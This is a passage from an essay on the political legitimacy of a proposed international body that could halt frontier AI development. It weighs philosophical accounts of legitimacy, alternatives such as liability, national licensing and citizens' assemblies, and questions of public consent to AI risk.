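Moving power to an international body can remove some checks. When an American bank lends to a disadvantaged client, lending laws and the constitution protect the client. Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, points out that nothing comparable protects a poor country borrowing from the World Bank. A body that could halt AI might likewise move decisions from companies subject to national courts to officials who answer to no court.

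### Standards that rise with power

Scherz thinks that most accounts hold international institutions either to minimal standards or to the democratic standards of states. Neither suits a group that includes both the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates technical matters, and the European Union, whose law people can invoke directly in court. She argues that the more power an institution has, the more it must do to be legitimate. Rules protect people's control over their own lives, but the power to make rules also threatens it. She measures that power along four dimensions:

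- **Scope:** how wide a range of issues the institution makes rules about.
- **Domain sensitivity:** how much those issues matter to people's lives, from technical details up to basic rights.
- **Applicability:** whether the rules apply directly or only after states have put them into national law.
- **Impact:** what the rules actually do, including unintended effects and effects on outsiders.

Scherz judges an institution by its actual power, regardless of what is written in its founding documents. If some states would find it almost impossible to ignore the institution's recommendations, she treats those recommendations as applying directly. She then sorts institutions into three levels.

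| Power | Which institutions | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minimal on all four dimensions | Respect them | Consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium | Above the minimum somewhere, but rules apply through states | Promote them | Rights to contest decisions | Rights to deliberate |
| High | Rules apply directly, and another dimension is high | Protect them | Representation through democratic states | Participation rights for individuals and states |

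Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. To promote human rights, an institution must make a credible effort to ensure that its own rules don't undermine them. To protect human rights, it must also prevent violations by others.

At every level the institution must be open to outside scrutiny and pass Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit. A halt body must therefore improve on the private baseline, but doing so doesn't exempt it from any requirement in the table. Scherz also doubts that having no institution is a sound baseline, because that may itself involve serious wrongs. If developers are wronging everyone by the risks they take, wronging people slightly less would do little to show that a halt body is legitimate.

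MIRI's proposed body would probably belong at the top level. Its scope is narrow, but it would restrict scientific research and could affect medicine. States would formally put its rules into national law, but American and Chinese inspectors would approve individual training runs, and a state that kept pursuing superintelligence could have its chips bombed. By Scherz's test, such rules apply directly, so the body would need representation through democratic states and participation rights for individuals as well as other states. A Council of two governments, one of them undemocratic, would fall far short of these requirements.

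On Scherz's account, an institution with more power must meet more demanding standards. The more dangerous it is to leave AI to private firms, the more power a halt body needs to deal with the risk, so a worse alternative would tend to raise the bar for the body's legitimacy. This reverses the comparative view's main argument. A halt body could lower the bar by accepting less power, for example by setting limits that each state enforced through its own courts, but it might then be too weak to stop a government that cheated.

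Defenders of a halt body can answer that no such body could both work and satisfy the top level. A halt that left out China would not stop frontier AI, but if China shared control of the body, it would not be run by democratic states alone. Scherz argues that democratic standards are too demanding if no international institution can meet them, because people then get no guidance about which institutions to support. Her own top level may be too demanding for the same reason.

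She leaves some room for adjustment, since the link between power and standards isn't strict and an institution's purpose also matters. A court, for instance, may be less accountable so that it can be impartial. A halt body could argue that its purpose requires speed, which might excuse an urgent order without public consultation. The need for speed wouldn't explain why the same two governments should keep control of the Council for decades.

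Defenders of a halt body may prefer to rely on Buchanan and Keohane, who set a less demanding standard and allow an exception when the alternative is grim. But a note in their 2006 article limits the scope of their standard. They observe that philosophers writing about states usually take legitimacy to include three claims: people have a moral obligation to obey all of the institution's rules, the institution may enforce them by coercion, and it may use coercion to keep others from operating in its domain. Buchanan and Keohane consider this too strong for global institutions, which generally neither wield coercive power nor claim so much authority.

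MIRI's coalition would come close to making all three claims, since it would use force even against states outside the treaty and it alone would decide which large training runs could go ahead. The reason given for a weaker standard therefore hardly applies to it.

The note doesn't completely rule out using Buchanan and Keohane's criteria. They wrote "generally", and their examples of global institutions include the UN Security Council, which can authorise war. They later judged the Council legitimate despite serious faults. But the Council depends on member states to supply the force, and it is unusual in a group made up mostly of bodies like the WTO.

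Buchanan's earlier account, from 2004, set a stricter standard for institutions that claim supremacy in making, applying and enforcing laws. As Choe describes it, such an institution must protect at least the most basic human rights, and do so by means that respect those rights. Neither condition depends on what the alternatives are. A body that could halt AI might meet the first condition by preventing a catastrophe, but fail the second if it did so by bombing a data centre with people inside. Choe thinks these conditions would disqualify too many real institutions, and says it is unclear whether Buchanan still accepted them.

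Choe also finds a gap in the later criteria, which do not directly require fair dealing or impartial review. For a halt body, impartial review would mean that a developer accused of exceeding the compute limit could take its case to someone outside the Council. Fair dealing would mean that American and Chinese laboratories faced the same penalties as everyone else. An institution could offer both without a world democracy, so the difficulty of global elections does not justify leaving out either requirement.

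### Who decides what a halt is for

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, object to judging AI governance only by its results. They observe that people discussing a pause in AI development, or a global agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, mainly ask about the pros and cons and whether the plan would work. This approach takes the goals as given and overlooks who chose them. They argue that AI governance is democratic only if the people affected by the technology decide its goals together.

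Suppose a ten-year moratorium on AI would delay a malaria treatment by five years. People in a country with a lot of malaria might accept a higher risk from AI than people in a rich country would, so they could agree with the Council about all the facts and still disagree about what to do.

Karlsson Schaffer (2010) makes a related criticism of Buchanan and Keohane in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*. He thinks they mistake political disagreements for a lack of information, which they propose to fix by making institutions more open. He would pay more attention to the people to whom an authority must justify itself. Even if the Council published every safety test it had, the malaria question would remain, and two governments would still be answering it for everybody.

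Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important properties it would need to be legitimate.

Erman and Furendal don't think tech companies have the authority to make decisions about AI on other people's behalf. They credit the companies with "epistemic authority", because others trust their knowledge of AI, and "market authority", because of their economic weight. But deciding for others requires authorisation, either directly, as when EU citizens elect a parliament, or by delegation from an elected body. Nobody has authorised the companies in either way. Even a company that faithfully passed on the public's worries would have no mandate to act on them. The most it could do is strengthen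 values such as openness and accountability, which might make democratic control easier later.

This criticism applies to private firms as well as to a halt body, but elected governments could delegate authority to a halt body, a response that companies don't have. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) argue that legitimate AI governance needs robust legal frameworks, which favours a treaty over voluntary promises by firms. They also warn that concentrated control by powerful states, as well as by corporations, could entrench global hierarchies. A treaty that put two powerful states in charge would face that objection.

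A defender of the comparative view could reply that a catastrophe would end everyone's chance to take part in decisions, while a halt that keeps people alive also preserves their ability to decide about AI later. This is a good argument for a short halt, particularly one that gives the public time to set up a better procedure, but a poor one for a moratorium that lasts decades without the public ever being consulted. It also depends on the danger being as great as the defender believes, and people would want a say in that judgement too.

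### Which parts of legitimacy a bad alternative can change

The right to rule, as Buchanan and Keohane define it, can be split into three parts: a global body's permission to enforce a halt, the target's reason to obey, and outsiders' duty not to obstruct. The body might have some of these without the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* similarly distinguishes a treaty body's liberty to issue directives and secure compliance from a power to impose duties on states. This distinction affects how much a comparison can prove, because, as Simmons notes, if legitimacy is only a liberty, an argument that an institution is justified comes much closer to showing that it is legitimate. Some of the disagreement between the comparative and threshold views may come from people using "legitimacy" to mean either the liberty or the power.

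A bad alternative can help most in justifying enforcement. Simmons thinks that anyone, with or without authority on board, may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp an overloaded lifeboat. He even thinks that the Nazi government was justified in punishing rapists, although it had no right to rule and no justification for existing. Similarly, if a training run were about to cause a catastrophe, a halt body could be justified in stopping it because anyone would be.

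This permission covers only a particular act in a particular crisis, and it ends when the crisis does. A rival company would have it too, so the permission can't give a halt body the sole right to license large training runs for decades. The lifeboat argument also works only if the danger is real, whereas a body with authority could expect compliance even from people who sincerely disagreed about that.

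How much a bad alternative changes the other two parts depends on whom the halt body is dealing with.

A frontier developer in a member state may think the danger is exaggerated, but its own work adds to the risk, and it is poorly placed to judge that work impartially. If it can't reliably avoid endangering people except by following a common rule, it has a reason to obey, even on Simmons's demanding account. The duty not to endanger people is more urgent when leaving the risk to private firms is more dangerous. But this reason holds only while the developer has no other reliable way to meet that duty. If a competent national regulator could coordinate with its counterparts abroad, the developer might meet the duty just as well by obeying that regulator.

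A government that never joined the treaty is in a different position. Suppose Brazil stays out, and a company there plans a training run above the limit. If the run is in fact dangerous, Brazil has a strong reason to stop it, and outsiders may be permitted to act if Brazil refuses. Bombing the data centre could kill people and start a war, so it would require much stronger evidence than cutting off its chip supply. None of this gives Brazil a reason to obey the Council's other orders, such as opening all its large data centres to inspectors, because Brazil could meet its duty to people abroad by regulating the company under its own laws.

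Brazil would probably owe the Council some restraint, such as not helping companies in member states evade the limits. Scherz holds that outsiders who are only affected by a legitimate institution's rules have a reason not to interfere, while those subject to the rules have a reason to comply. But if the Council enforced its limits against Brazil with sanctions and bombs, Brazil would no longer be just an outsider. On her account, Brazil could then demand a say in the rules, and the Council could not refuse simply by pointing to the danger.

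For an ordinary citizen, the main duty is not to obstruct the Council. A nurse in Kenya who has never trained a model would receive no orders from it, though a halt might delay a tool her clinic would have used. Simmons thinks that everyone has a moral reason not to undermine a justified institution, including people who never consented to it. The danger of leaving AI to private firms helps to show that the Council is justified, so it would be wrong for the nurse to help smuggle chips. She may still campaign against the halt or decline to help with it, because Simmons does not count simply refusing to take part as undermining an institution.

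If the nurse's sister is a graduate student working on more efficient training methods, the Council does have an order for her, because MIRI's treaty would ban her research. She could lose her career. One student's work usually adds very little to the danger, so the grim baseline is only a weak reason for her to obey, unless exempting small contributions would undo the halt. She could reasonably ask for a hearing and a say in how far the ban extends. The Council would owe her an answer even if every AI company were behaving recklessly.

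## The case that the comparison leaves out better alternatives

Some critics think that comparing a halt body with unaccountable firms sets up a false choice, because a halt body isn't the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Governments could also make developers pay for the harm they cause, license large training runs, take over the riskiest projects or set up a weaker international agency. If one of these would work well enough, the danger of leaving decisions to firms would be a reason to choose it, and would do little to justify a halt body. A ban on the graduate student's research would also be harder to defend.

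### What a rival has to show

The criterion of comparative benefit already allows for this objection. As Buchanan and Keohane apply it, an alternative counts against an institution if the alternative is feasible, provides significantly greater benefits, has tolerable transition costs and respects basic human rights.

The difficulty of replacing an existing institution helps to protect it from the objection that a better alternative is possible. Replacing the WTO, for example, would mean undoing decades of trade rules. A halt body that nobody has created yet has no such protection, and its supporters also have to show that it is feasible.

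Whether an alternative would do better than a halt body depends on what people count as the benefit. If the benefit is the power to stop every large training run in the world within a week, hardly any alternative could provide it, because that power is what defines a halt body. A fairer measure is how much an institution would lower the chance of a catastrophe, minus any harm it caused itself.

Suppose a global body that could halt AI would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, but a campaign to create one had only a one-in-four chance of success. National licences would cut the risk only to 10 per cent, but a campaign for them would have a three-in-four chance. On average, the first campaign would remove 4.5 percentage points of risk and the second 7.5.

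That would be a good reason to work on licences first, but it would do little to show that a halt body was illegitimate if governments created one anyway, because the long odds against creating it would no longer matter. People would then compare the halt body's 18-point reduction with the 10-point reduction from licences, and ask whether the halt body did enough extra harm to cancel the difference.

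These comparisons go wrong if they set a real option against an ideal one. The economist Harold Demsetz, in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), called this the "nirvana approach" and recommended comparing real institutions with one another. He warned that the approach is prone to three fallacies: that the grass is always greener, that there is a free lunch, and that people could be different (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, 2023).

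A supporter of a body that could halt AI could make all three mistakes. She might list the firms' failings and assume that international officials would do better, forget that a halt would delay medicines, and expect two rival governments to enforce the limits against their own armed forces. A critic who trusts the market could make the same mistakes by assuming that courts would measure every risk correctly, that this would cost nothing, and that executives would stop when they should.

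### Making developers pay, or making them ask first

Legal liability is the alternative Buterin would try first. In *d/acc*, he argues that most AI rules are tied too closely to current technology. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin points out that DeepSeek later trained a leading model for about $6 million. Liability avoids this problem because it depends on the harm someone causes, regardless of what the model cost to train.

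He would put liability mainly on users, who decide what an AI system does. Since some users could never pay for a large disaster, he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. A less familiar idea is to make equipment owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers.

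Liability easily meets the conditions about feasibility, cost and human rights. Courts already exist, and they offer the impartial review that Choe found missing from Buchanan and Keohane's criteria. But the benefit is small when the possible damage far exceeds what a company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans a training run with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion. A court can't take more than the company has, so the company can expect to lose at most 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Liability would therefore make it consider only half of one per cent of the expected harm to others, and none of the harm from a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

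Buterin also concedes that liability does not apply to militaries, which he thinks are the likeliest source of a catastrophe. Liability is therefore a good alternative to a halt body for harms a company could pay for, but a weak one for the disasters a halt body is meant to prevent.

A licence would work better against those disasters, because a regulator could refuse permission before anyone was harmed. Belfield (2024) describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* how national rules could develop into a licensing system. Companies would first tell the government about their largest planned training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches do. Regulators could also decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release. A company that refused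 to take part might lose access to advanced chips.

A national licensing system would give each government the power to halt its own developers. People who hold the threshold view would have much less to object to, at least in a democracy, because voters can replace the legislature that passed the law and a company can challenge a refusal in court. But if one government halted its developers, companies abroad could carry on.

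Belfield proposes spreading national licensing by controlling the supply of chips. An international agency would check each country's rules, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. He thinks this could work because many steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies. National governments would keep the power to refuse a training run, so no global body would need it.

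The agreement would still put heavy pressure on countries that don't make chips, much as a poor democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO. It would also depend on China needing foreign chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China had tried for decades to build its own supply chain without success. If China succeeds, the agreement will lose its leverage over one of the two countries that matter most. Better algorithms would also weaken the agreement, because it relies on Belfield's assumption that leading models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. A global body that relied on chip controls to halt AI would have the same weakness, which is why MIRI wants to ban research into more efficient training.

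### A joint project run by allied governments

Governments could also do the most dangerous work themselves. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies, which would share the cost of huge data centres and train frontier systems there. He compares it with private projects and with a project run by one national government, and ranks the three on seven properties:

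| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Non-adversarial, peaceful and hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he does not claim that they settle the debate. He puts private firms last on legitimacy because they would make decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee of sharing the benefits. A national project would have a similar problem, and he thinks it would also frighten other states into racing or even fighting. An allied project would answer to several elected governments.

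Belfield calls a project legitimate if people widely accept its process as fair and it spreads the benefits broadly. This is closer to perceived legitimacy than to the right to rule. A project could rank first in his table and still have no right to tell a company in India to stop training its own models.

The allied project would also build advanced AI, so it would replace a halt body only if the governments running it were much more cautious than the firms. It would end the race among the Western companies that joined, but the race with China could continue. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last stage of his plan.

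Buterin is wary of this sort of approach. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed that the United States race into a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin feared that this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and he thought it better to limit everyone equally. An allied project need not try to dominate China, but Chinese officials might not believe that.

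Even Belfield ranks the project last for feasibility. The closest model he finds is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs of an American-led project that became notorious for running late and over budget.

### An agency that could call a meeting

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a proposal for an international body with much less power than one that could halt AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release models, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

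Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposed institution could tell governments that a model had crossed a dangerous line and bring them together, but the text gives it no power to stop the model's developer. On Scherz's view, an institution with less power has fewer standards to meet, so this agency would be easier to justify than MIRI's Council. Its first supporters were also more varied. The 22 leaders who signed at the launch came from 20 countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Germany, and from the European Commission.

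Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the countries backing the call. The call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. It also does not ask anyone to slow down, according to the Romanian outlet DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call. DCNews also reports that Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would like an agency inside the UN but would accept one elsewhere if that kept governments from rejecting it.

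In IPS Journal in October 2026, a former chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) suggested strengthening the agency with mandatory risk registers, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. She would model the technical body on the one that assesses countries under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where approval requires "consensus minus one", so a country can't block a critical report about itself if everyone else supports it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could veto the technical body's findings.

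She also thinks governments could move quickly. They created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and in 1989 they set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) is less hopeful in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. He recalls that when the UN discussed AI at a summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution. He argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, such as the two world wars that led to the League of Nations and the UN.

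Chesterman acknowledges that states acted swiftly to protect the ozone layer. His doubts also apply to a halt body, probably more strongly, because governments would have to cede more to it than to an agency that can only call a meeting.

### Whether the race needs coercion

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, doubt that anyone needs the power to force developers to stop. They propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments.

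The argument relies on a distinction from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side would rather cooperate only if the other will too. The name comes from a story by Rousseau about hunters who need everyone's help to catch a stag. A hunter who fears the others will leave may settle for a hare he can catch alone.

An invented example shows how much can depend on whether each government expects the other to pause. Two governments each value a shared pause at 4 and a race between them at 2. A government that pauses while the other races gets 0, and one that races while the other pauses gets 3. If a government puts the probability that the other will pause at *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. A trustworthy report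 that the other side had paused could be enough to keep both from racing.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. Each government will then race even if it is certain that the other has paused. Trustworthy reports no longer help, and a pause will hold only if somebody can punish the side that breaks it.

Landemore and Tang think AI is a stag hunt, because a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone. That is plausible if the leaders of both countries believe in the danger. A leader who thinks the danger is small, or that a lead in AI would bring lasting military dominance, may see a prisoner's dilemma instead.

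If they are right about the race, the assembly's job is to provide assurance. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and define the thresholds they use. An independent assembly might be more credible. It could also answer Erman and Furendal's complaint by giving ordinary people a say in what AI governance is for.

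An assembly that can't give orders doesn't need the kind of right to rule that a body that could halt AI does. But it would need access to Chinese and American laboratories, and both governments would have to believe what it told them. Beijing might suspect Western influence over the assembly, and Washington might doubt that Chinese members could speak freely.

### Recording who said yes

The most modest alternative could start inside one company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that AI companies record each consequential decision before acting on it, including decisions made long before a release, such as which incidents to treat as minor. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether the company could still reverse it. If an executive overrode a warning, the record would name the executive.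 The company would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary.

Under the three-stage plan, a company would first publish its arrangements voluntarily. A contract would then give the supervisor the power to stop the company's work, and finally a law would make the arrangement permanent. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication, which one company could begin without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. They accept that records alone do not make anyone accountable, because someone must also be able to impose consequences.

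A supervisor whose power came from a contract would have the consent of the company it could stop, so it would satisfy even Simmons. If every leading company signed such a contract with the same supervisor, the supervisor could stop them all at once. But a company that wanted to keep racing could refuse to sign, and militaries would probably not sign at all. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow only its own work.

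### The sovereignty objection

Some opponents of a global body that could halt AI think a self-governing nation is already the better alternative. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* makes this case in response to an open letter in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. According to The Dossier, self-governing people can handle a powerful technology better than a supranational committee, and the proposal would let an international body usurp the authority of American government, laws and courts.

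The article adds several practical complaints:

- China could cheat, because nobody can observe progress in AI from a satellite and inspectors could not check companies across a vast authoritarian country. Only the United States would really slow down.
- The committee's members would probably be the people who signed the letter, since experts who disagreed would not want to join. Being good at training AI does not make someone good at statecraft.
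- Established companies could meet the committee's rules more easily than their competitors, so the rules would protect them.
- A slowdown could deny a cancer patient the treatment that would have saved him.

The Dossier compares the plan to the Paris climate agreement. It says that under that agreement the United States promised immediate cuts while China let its emissions rise until about 2030.

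The point about self-government is a serious one, and Buchanan and Keohane's presumption in favour of democratic consent supports it. Under MIRI's draft, though, Americans would lose less control than almost anyone else, because their government could veto the Council's decisions. Voters in Kenya or Brazil would have more reason to complain about lost sovereignty. They could make the same complaint about American firms, since a system trained in California could endanger Kenyans, who have no vote in American elections. Respect for self-government therefore counts against both a Council of two governments and leaving decisions to one country's companies.

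Inspection may be less hopeless than The Dossier suggests. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites. But a much smaller cluster would be far easier to conceal, and MIRI's treaty covers clusters not much more powerful than 16 processors.

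The worry that rules protect established companies applies to national licences as much as to a global body that could halt AI. The worry about the cancer patient also applies if a national regulator refuses the training run that would have produced his treatment.

### If the rivals fail, and if they are only slow

Defenders of a halt body can reply that none of these alternatives can stop a race across borders by itself. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States refused every licence for a large training run, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agency could call a meeting about this, an assembly could confirm it, and the American companies could publish excellent records, but the Chinese company could still carry on. If the main benefit of a halt body is that all developers stop together, an alternative that stops only some of them may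 provide much less of that benefit.

A combination of the alternatives might do better. The United States and China could each pass a licensing law and refuse to license large training runs as long as the other did the same. An international agency would check compliance, and each country's own courts and police would enforce the law. If each government prefers to hold back as long as the other does (a stag hunt), this could provide most of the benefit of a halt body without giving anyone the power to bomb a data centre. If each is better off racing whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma), one would eventually cheat. A halt body run by the same two governments might then fail too, because each could veto action against itself.

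The case for a halt body would be much stronger if governments had tried the alternatives and found that they could not prevent a race. Buchanan and Keohane's exception for a flawed institution applies only if no other arrangement is feasible, and that failure would help to show that the condition was met. But it would not rule out a better halt body, such as one with the same powers as MIRI's Council but more members, an outside court and an expiry date. This body could stop a race across borders as well as the Council could, so the objection that other alternatives cannot do so does not apply to it.

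If this better body was not feasible because the United States and China would refuse to join it, the two governments could not use their own refusal to justify keeping control. A landlord who refuses to install a fire escape can't defend his building as the safest one available. A small country, however, might reasonably accept the Council as the best it could get.

On the threshold view, the Council would have no right to obedience from people who had no say in it, even if every rival failed.

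The verdict is different if the alternatives would work but are slow to set up. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or even decades. It is fair to count the risk of waiting among the transition costs in Buchanan and Keohane's test. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, the risk over ten years is about 18 per cent. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, the ten-year risk is about 1 per cent, and most people would want a better reason to give anyone emergency powers over the world's computers.

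At the higher figure, there is a good case for a temporary halt body with only the powers that the slower institutions cannot yet provide. Those powers might include an emergency stop, but they would not include a permanent ban on research, because licensing could eventually deal with dangerous projects one at a time.

The body should also have to hand over its powers once the other institutions were ready. Buchanan and Keohane argue that if an institution keeps performing badly when it could improve, people can infer that its leaders are incompetent or not serious about its purpose. Their example is the UN Commission on Human Rights, which had notorious abusers among its members and Libya as its chair in 2003. If a halt body found reasons to delay every handover, people would suspect its leaders of the same failings.

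This argument assumes that governments could create the halt body sooner than the alternatives. The IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and it has no power to shut down a country's reactors. If the alternatives were ten years away, a halt body that took fifteen years to negotiate would come too late to cover the wait.

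## Whether people have consented to the risk, or would consent to a halt

If everyone had agreed to let a few companies gamble with their lives, leaving the decision to those companies would be much less wrong. Most of the companies' critics assume that nobody has agreed. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, complained that about six people were deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent".

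Supporters of a global body that could halt AI often argue that AI companies are imposing a risk people have not consented to. But people have not consented to a halt either, so supporters have to explain why the lack of consent counts against the companies and not against the halt.

### A taxi driver who asks first

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a thought experiment in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. If the driver asked whether he should try to jump the gap, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, you would say no.

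Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. He acknowledges three differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, and far more is at stake, both good and bad. Altman has also asked hardly any of the people whose lives he might be risking, whereas the driver asks his passengers. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

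That is least obvious for the difference in stakes, because a model might also do much more good than saving five minutes. A passenger having a heart attack might tell the driver to jump. Häggström is more convincing about the missing estimate. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, so their uncertainty is no excuse for going ahead.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and no catastrophe followed. This does not show that the decision was safe, because risky decisions can also turn out well. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but recommended further work, and the project went ahead with the first test in July 1945 anyway.

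In 2016, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was working on a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a hostile essay, complains that OpenAI never did it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes a more recent remark by Altman that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He was explaining why OpenAI is less strict about safety guardrails than Anthropic, and he may not have had extinction in mind, but he didn't say how the world might refuse to accept those bad things.

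A surgeon needs a competent adult's informed consent before operating, and the patient may refuse. Häggström sees a serious difficulty in applying the same rule to Altman, which he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's 2006 work on using informed consent outside medicine. Almost no large project could go ahead if every affected person had a veto. But Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for anything less than a veto, because people cannot opt out.

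Giving every affected person a veto would block even popular projects. Suppose a new railway affects a thousand people, and each has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to it, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't prevent other patients from having theirs, but one neighbour who vetoed the railway would stop it for everybody.

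Häggström accepts the difficulty and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit engineering projects that affect a whole society. Coal-fired power stations, for example, are also built without asking everyone in the world. Harris's complaint therefore has to mean more than that eight billion people did not each consent.

### What could stand in for everyone's consent

Häggström proposes collective democratic consent instead. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw none. That has changed a little. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that AI data centres were prominent in major American races as the November midterm elections approached. But the debate over data centres is about local electricity and water, which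 is still some way from a vote on whether to risk human extinction.

An American who loses a fair vote has had the same say as her neighbours, but a nurse in Kenya has no vote in an American election, however fair it is. Her government can ban a chatbot, but the ban would not protect her from a disaster that began in a Californian data centre.

The South African columnist Steven Boykey Sidley, who quotes Harris in the Daily Maverick, wants to put AI to a vote but admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". The choice of question would matter because a majority might vote to pause AI but also vote against letting foreign inspectors into their country's data centres. A world vote would also need someone to write the question and run the count in countries that don't hold free elections.

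Parliaments could consent for their voters instead. If Kenya's elected parliament ratified a treaty creating a halt body, the nurse would have an indirect say in it, which she does not have in OpenAI's decisions. Under MIRI's draft, though, she would have little say after ratification unless the Council chose to admit Kenya. People living under a dictator would not have even an indirect say in ratification.

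Another substitute is hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to if asked. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient. A defender of the companies might argue that any reasonable person who understood the possible benefits of AI would accept some risk to get them.

Reasonable, informed people disagree about how much risk of extinction to accept in return for advanced AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed calling the highest chance someone would accept their "Faust parameter". His own is 2 per cent, because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give a figure for his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is in double digits. He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving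 35 releases would be slightly less than half.

People differ in their circumstances as well as their opinions. Suppose advanced AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone this year. A woman has a disease that kills half the people who have it within a year, and AI would produce a drug that cuts her risk of dying from it to 30 per cent. With AI, her chance of surviving the year rises from 50 per cent to 66.5 per cent, while her healthy neighbour's falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 95. She has good reason to accept the gamble and he has good reason to refuse it, so reasonable people would not all accept the same risk.

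People in Kenya would face the same chance of extinction as people in San Francisco, but they would get much less of the profits, tax revenue and well-paid work. A bargain that is reasonable for an OpenAI shareholder could be a bad one for the nurse. Companies could improve the bargain by sharing the benefits, but she would still not have agreed to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors have to guess what an unconscious patient would want, but the nurse can answer for herself.

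That leaves tacit consent, which people are supposed to give through their conduct. John Locke thought that someone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. A defender of the companies could similarly argue that many people have tacitly accepted the risk by using chatbots, and that states have done so by letting developers continue when they could stop them.

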